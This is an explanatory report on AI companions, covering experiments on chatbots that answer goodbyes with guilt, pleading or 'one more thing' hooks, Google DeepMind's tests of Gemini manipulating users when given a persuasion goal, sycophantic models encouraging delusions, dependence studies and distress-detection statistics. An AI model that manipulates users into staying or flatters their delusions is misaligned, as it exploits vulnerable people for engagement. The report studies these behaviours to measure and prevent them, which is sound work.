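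Participants rated how angry, guilty and curious Jessie's reply had made them, and how enjoyable they had expected further conversation to be. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five lines, but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the effect. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have decided that they must have been curious because they had stayed.

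Another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the role of curiosity. "One more thing" raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed about the same. The line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

The messages suggest that "engagement" overstates some people's interest in continuing. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about 75% of them, people said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A company that counts messages would record both replies as a success. Many participants were being polite to a computer, like the people in Clifford Nass's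 experiments.

It is unclear how well these results apply to everyday use. The experimenters ended a paid session and told participants to say goodbye, so participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. Nobody measured whether they slept worse or felt lonelier. If "one more thing" kept users for 82 seconds every night, that would add up to about eight hours a year, but users would probably stop responding to it after a while.

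### What they cost the company

The separate experiment on what users think of the company included 1,137 people, bringing the total to 3,458, though the abstract says 3,300. Participants imagined using an app from an invented company and read one exchange in which a user said goodbye. Those who saw the chatbot restrain or plead with the user were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. They were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued.

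De Freitas and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which manipulation keeps users talking but makes them trust the company less. The trade-off barely appears for the most effective tactic, teasing users with "one more thing". People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to leave the app, complain about it or want the company punished. A company that cared only about keeping customers would therefore have little reason to give up this tactic, though it would have good reason to stop its app from begging users to stay.

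The downsides might be greater in real life, where users would see the same trick repeatedly. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent. Some participants in the first experiment later complained about Jessie on Reddit. One called it "possessive and clingy", and another said it was like an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

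De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, or at least consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". The second option offers users little reassurance, because companies have the most reason to keep the tactics that people object to least.

### How little emotional understanding this takes

Jessie used the same line for everyone in a group, regardless of how they felt or what they had been talking about. The researchers' list of 60 phrases could detect many goodbyes. A program much simpler than today's chatbots could therefore use these tactics, and removing emotion recognition from companions wouldn't prevent them. Commercial apps can detect somewhat more goodbyes than a word list, because a language model can recognise "my eyes are closing" as one, but this takes far less understanding than working out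 whether the user is lonely.

A companion can also appeal to users' desire to look after others, even if it can't detect how those users feel. Children of the Digital Age, which teaches online safety, describes a 2026 paper in which De Freitas calls this "caregiving system capture". The idea is that people may become attached to a companion partly because they believe it needs them. Children in the 1990s regularly checked on their Tamagotchis, simple electronic pets that couldn't perceive emotion.

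### Appeals fitted to a mood

The dual-use objection raises a more serious worry, that a companion will fit its appeals to the user's mood. Similar fears about advertising are much older. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the targets of advertising to people assailed by demons that make them crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. People also feared that subliminal messages would make them buy things without knowing why, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the power of such messages as "almost certainly wildly exaggerated". Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that critics had vastly overestimated the power of advertising in general.

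Some websites have tried to shame people out of declining an offer, with buttons such as "No, I like paying full price". Every visitor sees the same button, but an AI companion can tailor its appeal to one person.

It is uncertain how much tailoring adds to persuasion, and Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies with different results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual information mattered more. The two studies defined personalisation differently, which may partly explain the difference. A psychological profile is more stable than a mood, so neither result shows what would happen if a companion timed its appeals to when a user felt worst.

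A companion's gain from this depends partly on how well it reads moods. In the earlier invented example of the lonely or bored user at midnight, perfect mood-reading raised the average stay from 20 minutes to 35. Mood-reading that was right 60% of the time would raise it only to 23 minutes. Given the AttuneBench results, mood-reading may currently add only a little, but three extra minutes per user would be valuable to a company with millions of users. The company could also learn by trial and error that a particular user stays whenever the companion mentions being lonely, without identifying the user's emotion.

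Advertising gives companies another way to profit from what users reveal. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai already carried adverts when they were audited. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) objects to the spread of advertising in companion apps because people expect intimacy, trust and validation from these conversations. If a man has just told his companion that he can't sleep, a recommendation for a sleeping aid may sound like advice from a friend.

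A person can also detect the vulnerability. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that small companion sites, many run by one person, use emotional attachment to make money. Their developers can read users' private chats.

### Testing whether language models manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test whether their company's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate them. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to push them towards one side. For half of these people, the researchers also told it to use manipulative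 tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. For the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

A language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they only set a goal. A company that gives its chatbot a goal could therefore get manipulation without asking for it.

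More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. Gemini was generally more persuasive than the cards on policy and investment, but telling it to manipulate usually made no significant difference to how many people it persuaded. Manipulative instructions did, however, lead more people to strengthen their existing views on investments and more people to switch supplements.

In conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, people were less likely to come to agree with it. Such appeals may backfire, or Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting. Similarly, in the farewell experiment, "Please don't leave, I need you!" produced the fewest extra messages of the five manipulative lines. Open emotional pressure may be less effective than it looks, at least on people who are new to the chatbot.

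These experiments used short conversations, didn't cover companionship, and didn't target vulnerable people. Results also differed between topics and countries, particularly between India and the other two countries. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a year with a trusted companion.

AI researchers have also built automated tests. *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulation, including emotional coercion, over several turns of conversation, with a language model playing the user. This avoids harming anyone but can't establish whether a real person would give in. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models which manipulate more than others on one task don't necessarily do so on another, so a model's score on a general test may be a poor guide to how it would behave as a companion. The highest rates of manipulation occurred only when the prompt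 explicitly permitted it, and the paper says the behaviour it found is unlikely to cause substantial harm in the near term.

### A choice, or at least an oversight

A companion doesn't have to answer a goodbye with manipulation. Flourish did so in none of 200 replies, so its true rate under the same conditions is probably below 1.5%. Flourish may be a special case, because it is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and didn't sell premium extras at the time of the audit. But Chai, which carried adverts and sold extras, still had a rate less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. FitTrack's Laura had also managed without such tactics, even though her users said sentimental goodbyes.

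Preventing manipulative replies to goodbyes needn't be technically difficult. A developer could use a list of farewell phrases to find goodbyes and have another model check each reply before the user sees it. The companion could still say that it had enjoyed the conversation, but it shouldn't beg the user to stay or hold something back until they agree to.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the apps produce these replies. Developers may have written instructions that encourage them, or they may be an unintended result of training. People often say "Leaving already?" to each other, so a language model could easily have learned it from human writing. Neither the working paper nor the Harvard Gazette article includes a response from the companies.

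The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be negligent, as when someone influences another person without caring whether the method gives that person a reason to do what the influencer wants. On this view, a company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its chatbot achieves them would be manipulating users even if it didn't intend to. The case against such a company is stronger now that researchers have published a simple way to check.

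Better behaviour by the largest companies won't protect everyone. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that as popular platforms tightened their rules, smaller apps with weak age checks courted the users those platforms had turned away.

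## Attachment and dependence: usage records, surveys and a month-long trial

Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for comfort in a way that displaces other people or that the user finds hard to reduce. A companion that begs its user to stay may prolong a conversation by a minute or two, but a dependent user will come back without being asked. Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. For example, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked people whether their companion was "irreplaceable to me" and whether they felt an urge to use it "more and more". The first question is about attachment, which may do no harm, since a widow could call her companion irreplaceable and still have lunch with friends every day. The second question comes closer to measuring dependence.

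### How many people use AI for emotional support

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations from the company's own records, so that nobody had to read them. Excluding requests to write stories and other content, 2.9% were personal exchanges in which someone wanted advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the total.

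OpenAI's records give similar figures. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involve games or role-play. It concludes that the idea of AI becoming people's therapist and companion is a myth, but 1.9% of 2.5 billion is about 48 million messages a day.

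The share also depends on how each company defines emotional use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* has a broader category, "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play and accounts for 11% of use. In about 6% of the conversations Anthropic examined from March and April 2026, users sought personal guidance. That category is wider than the one Anthropic used in 2025, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use has doubled.

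Surveys count people instead, and their figures are much larger. The four rows below come, in order, from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, and Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*.

| People surveyed | What they used AI for | Share |
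|---|---|---|
| People in 70 countries | Emotional support | 67% monthly, 43% weekly, 15% daily |
| British adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
| US adults who use the internet | Social interaction with a language model | 27% |
| US teenagers | AI companions | 72% at least once |

Only a small share of conversations may be emotional even when a large share of people use chatbots for emotional support. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, or 5,000 in total. If 67 of them each talk about their feelings in two conversations, then 67% of the people have used the chatbot for emotional support, but only 134 conversations, or 2.7%, were emotional.

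Daily use is harder to reconcile with the companies' records. If 15 of the 100 people sought support every day, they would have 450 emotional conversations a month. For these to be only 2.9% of the total, the 100 people would need to have about 15,500 conversations a month, or about five a day each. The British figure fits better, because four daily users would have 120 emotional conversations, or 2.4% of 5,000.

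Several things could explain why the 70-country figures are so high. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* describes the weekly users as turning to AI for "emotional support or personal issues", which could include asking how to word an email to an ex-husband. The project also interviewed people through AI software, which may have attracted keen AI users. One round had 1,058 participants, or about 15 per country, too few to show much about any single country. The companies' records may miss some emotional use. Most people use Claude for work and may discuss personal problems in another app, and someone who returns to the same chat every night may be counted as having one conversation.

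People's stated reasons for using a chatbot aren't a reliable guide either. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 244 who donated their transcripts, more than 80% of chats revolved around emotional and social support. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but many of these users probably started for entertainment and then kept using the chatbots for company.

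### A few users with most of the emotional conversations

None of these figures measures how many people are dependent. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out in two linked studies, an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports both.

For the first analysis, the researchers wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer a question about a conversation. One asked whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name such as "honey". Others looked for signs of loneliness or dependence. The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. They compared a random sample of users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least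 one day.

Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier. Only the top tenth regularly showed the signs it detects, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group. Over three months, most power users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a few users' conversations became steadily more emotional.

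The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups didn't. Those who did had more conversations in which they sought support or expressed affection, which suggests the classifiers were detecting something real.

Usage records can't show why some people's conversations became more emotional. A man who starts calling ChatGPT "love", for example, may be doing so because he recently got divorced.

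### The four-week trial

In the second study, researchers gave people ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, and each received $100. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day (such as their most treasured memory), a practical one (such as budgeting), or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

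Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use" (compulsive or unhealthy use). The findings differ in what they can show about cause and effect.

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Neither the version of ChatGPT nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes | Causal test, because researchers assigned both at random |
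| On average, people were less lonely at the end, but also socialised less | Change over time, with no chatbot-free group for comparison |
| People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use | Correlation, because people chose how much to use it |
| People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more dependent | Correlation |

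The first finding comes from the current version of the trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Phang and colleagues had reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still says that the kind of chatbot and conversation influenced dependence.

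The earlier result is weak because people chose how long to talk, and the version they got may have affected that choice. For example, the engaging voice might keep most lonely people talking for an hour a day, while only the loneliest would type for that long. Among people who spent an hour a day, the text users would then be lonelier than the voice users, so voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

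The lack of significant effects doesn't prove that voice and topic make no difference. The groups were small, people in the voice groups could also type, and more than 60% of those recruited didn't finish. If people who felt themselves becoming dependent dropped out, the results would not include them.

The fall in loneliness might also have happened without ChatGPT. In the two-week trial described by UBC, using a chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day in a journal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a better design for this question because it compared people who chatted with Replika to a control group that used no AI.

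### Heavy use and loneliness

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is the best-known result of the OpenAI and MIT studies, and it has at least three possible explanations. Long chatbot conversations may replace time with friends. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Something else may also cause both. For example, a woman whose husband goes abroad for a month might use ChatGPT more and feel lonelier because he is away.

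The trial doesn't show which of these is right. Most participants talked for little more than the required five minutes a day, and a few talked for far longer. The heaviest tenth of users had most often been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic, so an engaging manner may lead some people to talk longer, though the researchers didn't test that.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Repeated measurements of the same people can show whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first, but they can't rule out a third cause of both, such as a spouse leaving.

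The Character.AI study suggests that the link between heavy use and well-being varies from person to person. Stanford HAI reports that intense use went with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship. People who told their chatbots more sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. But intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well. These are also correlations. Somebody with suicidal thoughts has more sensitive things to disclose and is likely to score badly on well-being, whatever the chatbot does.

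### Wanting more and liking less

The best causal evidence on attachment comes from the British trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues. The researchers distinguished liking (how much someone enjoys an experience) from wanting (the urge to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, may want cigarettes as much as ever while enjoying them less each year.

Similarly, the sadness trial participants felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily chatbot. Over the month, their sense of being understood fell by almost 2 points a week, also faster with the warm versions.

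The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. About a quarter would have landed in that group if everyone's ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many people are dependent. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics, compared with a cold one that discussed politics, there was one extra person for every 11.

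The topic also had an effect of its own. People assigned to emotional conversations relied on the chatbot about 9 points more than those assigned to political ones, and the gap widened over the month. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group of people who had talked to the chatbot only once suggests that political conversations did some good and emotional ones did no harm. This is less certain because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

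At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People who had used it for a month were twice as likely to do so as people who had used it once. Politeness to computers doesn't easily explain this difference. Still, saying goodbye to a chatbot after a month of short daily chats doesn't necessarily mean someone is dependent on it, and nobody in the trial had to give up a companion they had used for several years.

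### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app, soon after Italy's data protection authority had acted against it. Companions that had flirted for months began to change the subject. Many users felt that the companion they knew was gone, although its name and face were the same. They described their grief on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

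OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, which it had restored in August 2025 after users complained. On 13 February 2026 it permanently retired the model from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them again protested and said they were losing a friend or partner.

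These episodes show that some people are attached enough to be hurt by the loss, but they don't show how common such attachment is, because people who are indifferent to a change rarely post about it. The survey by Phang and colleagues covers more ordinary users. Both its power users and its random sample appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and the power users reported slightly more distress.

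Attachment also makes a faulty companion harder to fix. If a company makes a sycophantic companion more honest, its users may feel that a friend has turned cold. The company might make the change less upsetting by giving notice and changing the model gradually, but users would still depend on its decisions. In surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots and only about 34% trusted the companies that build them.

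### Would better understanding reduce dependence?

None of these studies varied how accurately a chatbot understood its users and then measured dependence, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it suggests that understanding has little to do with why people become attached, because the benefits they describe don't require it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in relationships with AI companions said constant availability was a key reason they stayed. One said that with AI, "it's instant, immediate, and very easy." Others liked not being judged, or not having to burden friends and family.

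The British trial suggests the same thing, because warmth increased attachment while remembering earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Making a companion less warm might therefore limit dependence better than making it less perceptive.

A companion with better emotional understanding could still deepen dependence in people who are already struggling. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes research by Xie and Pentina (2022), who found that distressed and isolated people could become attached to Replika when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security. A companion that understood them better would probably support them better, which might give them less reason to look for support elsewhere.

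Emotional understanding might also help a companion notice that someone is becoming dependent. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes work on this problem at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm to see how relationships with chatbots developed and went wrong. They are also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which could let developers test a product without putting anyone at risk. They hope eventually to identify when to warn a user or change how the chatbot responds.

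Both methods have limits. Court documents describe only cases that ended badly, so we can't learn from them how often people show the same warning signs without coming to harm. If 1,000 people tell a chatbot that it is their only friend and two of them come to serious harm, the court documents will describe only those two. A simulated user can imitate attachment but has no friends, so testing with one can't measure whether attachment leads people to neglect theirs.

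Time spent talking is a simpler warning sign, which an app can measure without recognising any emotion, but the Character.AI results suggest that it is a poor guide on its own. A housebound man who talks to a companion for two hours a day may have nobody else to talk to, while a student who does the same may be cancelling plans with her flatmates. A one-hour limit would protect the student but take away much of the man's company. To tell them apart, a companion would have to know something about their lives and ask about the rest.

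Hancock, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report from a Stanford workshop, argue that companions should help people practise for human relationships instead of replacing them. On that view, a companion that noticed the student's cancelled plans would encourage her to go out. The report also proposes closer partnerships between companies, which hold the data, and universities, whose researchers are more independent. The workshop was one such partnership, co-organised with Anthropic. Its participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster, and the report leaves open how companions affect people overall.

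## Missed distress: safety tests, company figures and court cases

Users may tell an AI companion that they want to die. The safety claim matters most here, because a system that misses such a message or answers it badly could contribute to a death. The evidence comes from tests with messages of distress, figures OpenAI has published about ChatGPT, and lawsuits by bereaved families.

A system can fail a user in distress in three ways. Suppose again that someone asks for a recipe and adds that nobody would notice if they were gone.

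| Failure | What happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The chatbot gives the recipe and nothing else | Better recognition of distress |
| Noticing and not acting | Monitoring software flags the message, but the chatbot carries on and nobody reads the flag | A decision about what each flag should trigger |
| Making things worse | The chatbot agrees that nobody would notice | Different training, or different goals for the product |

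Emotion recognition fails only when a system doesn't detect the user's distress. A harmful reply may still show poor emotional understanding, which includes predicting how a reply will affect someone. But a model can also give a harmful reply because its training made it too agreeable, and a company can ignore a correct warning from its own software.

### Tests with messages of distress

*Chatbots and mental health* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and Oğuz-Uğuralp, 2023), an early study of companion apps, found that the apps were often unable to recognise distress and respond appropriately. Part of its evidence came from real consumers' conversations with chatbots, a small but appreciable minority of which showed signs of a mental health crisis. Consumers reacted badly to unhelpful or risky replies, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them. The language models of the time were much weaker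 than today's, so the study is now mainly useful as history.

Later models recognise distress better but have other faults. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore et al., 2025) compared the behaviour of models such as GPT-4o with medical guidance on how therapists should behave. The models, including larger and newer ones, expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers attributed to sycophancy. A model can have either fault even when it recognises the user's state correctly. It might correctly infer that a user has schizophrenia and then treat him as dangerous, or recognise that he is frightened of his neighbours and agree that they are spying on him.

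Moore and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace therapists, partly because a therapeutic alliance requires human characteristics, such as having something at stake. Users in the Therabot trial reported a strong alliance with a chatbot, which complicates this argument. But a patient can feel allied with a therapist who is harming them. The case against replacing therapists is stronger if it is based on the inappropriate replies.

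Ordinary companion platforms also host characters that present themselves as therapists. For *The Risks of AI Companion Chatbots as Mental Health Support*, the Consumer Federation of America talked about mental health with five of the most-used ones on Character.AI and found weak guardrails and sycophancy. Five open-ended conversations can show that these faults exist on the platform, but not how often users encounter them.

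To estimate how often a model fails, researchers need many more messages. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five language models on more than 2,000 user messages covering six categories of crisis, an average of over 300 per category. That is still a small sample for a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If a model answered all 300 messages properly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 bad replies among a million people in distress.

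The wording of the messages matters at least as much as their number. A keyword list can catch "I want to kill myself", but the remark in the recipe request contains none of the usual words. A test of explicit statements would therefore overestimate how well a system handles people who only hint at their distress.

### When the detector misses and the chatbot doesn't

Many products can detect distress both through the chatbot, which reads the message to reply, and through a separate classifier, which checks it for signs of danger. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) gives figures for both from Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of 800 conversations. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found another 80 that were high-risk, but Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of those 80.

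If all 456 flags were right, Ash's classifier caught 85% of the 536 high-risk conversations and missed 80. The chatbot itself responded properly in all but three of those 80. This is encouraging for the safety claim, because the part of the system that understood the conversation made up for most of what the classifier missed.

The three remaining conversations amount to a false-negative rate of 0.56% among the 536 high-risk conversations. MindSite News reports a slightly lower rate, 0.38%, because it divides by all 800 conversations, including those in which nobody was at risk. The classifier flagged more than half of the 800, so they were presumably not typical of everyday use, and neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often the system would miss an ordinary user at risk.

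As a loose comparison with human care, the article also reports that about half of each year's suicides are by people already receiving mental health treatment. Therapists can't prevent every death, but this figure doesn't measure how often they miss distress, because many of these patients' therapists may have known about the danger and done what they could.

### What OpenAI found among its users

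On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious trouble involving psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also compares an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with earlier models.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
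|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, updated version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Some people appear in more than one column. The suicide figure counts users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, so it leaves out anyone who only hinted.

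These figures show how many people a fault in ChatGPT could affect. If it answered only 1% of the 1.2 million badly, that would be 12,000 people a week. The figures don't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and with 800 million users, ChatGPT will receive messages from many of them.

OpenAI says more than 170 clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal answers, analysing replies and rating their safety. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

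One published example shows how the company wants ChatGPT to answer a terrified user who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks whether the user could talk to a doctor or a friend. This is much better than agreeing with the belief or giving only a phone number. It also writes "Let's keep talking", which may be right for someone in a panic. In another example, a user says they prefer talking to AI. ChatGPT replies that they deserve connection with people too, then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question could help the user think about their friendships, but it also prolongs the conversation.

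Scores on the automated tests rose sharply, especially for psychosis and emotional reliance, partly because of how OpenAI made the tests. In an addendum to the model's safety report, OpenAI says it built the new tests in these two areas around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 80% of difficult messages well but fail on different ones. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally good. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and the gains may not either.

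Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the automated scores, which used a different older model for comparison, but it is better evidence that a person would notice the change. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so for perhaps a quarter of them it is unclear what a good answer would have been.

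OpenAI also estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in real use. The announcement doesn't give the original rate. A 65% reduction could take failures from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If a million people in distress each received one reply, those two outcomes would differ by more than 30,000 bad replies.

### One flag in eight

OpenAI compares the search for people in danger to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are in danger, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,425 people who are in danger and 9,985 who are not. Both accuracy figures are invented, and they are generous.

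| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are right, which is one in eight. In general, if p is the share of users in danger, r the share of those whom the detector catches, and f the share of other users it flags by mistake, then

P(danger | flag) = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

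Because p is so small, false alarms outnumber correct ones. If the detector caught all 1,500 people but had the same false-alarm rate, only 13% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 59%.

The same problem affects estimates of how many people are in danger. Suppose 0.05% of users were in danger, and a detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. It would flag 0.147% of all users, and a company that counted every flag as correct would report 0.15%, three times the true rate. OpenAI calls its numbers initial estimates and acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change them significantly.

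### What each mistake costs

Whether one flag in eight is good enough depends on what happens next. Let B be the good done by acting when someone is in danger, and C the harm done by acting when they aren't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

P × B > (1 − P) × C

where P is the probability that the flag is right. With P at one in eight, B has to be more than seven times C. A gentle question easily passes. If a companion asks the person who wanted a recipe, "Did you mean that nobody would notice?", seven people may be slightly puzzled, and the eighth may get to talk about it. Sending the police to eight homes is much harder to justify, because an unexpected visit can frighten or even endanger the seven who were fine.

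Human review lies between the two. At ChatGPT's scale in October 2025, the detector in the example would produce about 9 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to read, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would need about 4,000. At that scale, strangers would also read millions of private conversations, most of them from people in no danger.

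False alarms can also drive away the people a detector is meant to help. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, an expert named Giovanelli says that teenagers may find a chatbot more appealing than confiding in their parents or an older therapist. A girl who learns that her AI companion alerts her mother whenever she sounds miserable may stop telling it anything. An irrelevant crisis message can also take the place of useful help, as when the Llama model tested by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues offered crisis resources instead of a medical answer.

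If a system misses a user's distress, that user may die, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each person found, provided that the response is mild. This favours a system that can vary its response, asking a question when the signs of distress are unclear and urging the user to get help when they are strong. A system that can only carry on as normal or give a crisis line number will usually respond wrongly to some users.

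### How a longer conversation changes the sum

The example counts each user once, but a detector may check every message. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, and a user who is well sends 50 in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. About 390,000 of the million users would be wrongly flagged each week, and fewer than 1 in 250 flagged users would be in danger. A detector that checks each message separately therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that judges the whole conversation.

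Repeated flags should still count for more than a single one. Before any flag, the odds that a user is in danger are about 1 to 666. A flag is 95 times more likely for a user in danger (95%) than for one who isn't (1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 7. If a second flag were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 95 again and make danger 93% likely.

But the same cause often produces both flags. A novelist writing about a suicidal character, for example, will set off the detector in every chapter. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged users are like this and always trigger the detector, the probability of danger after a second flag is 55%, not 93%. Requiring two flags before acting would also raise the number of people missed from 75 to 146.

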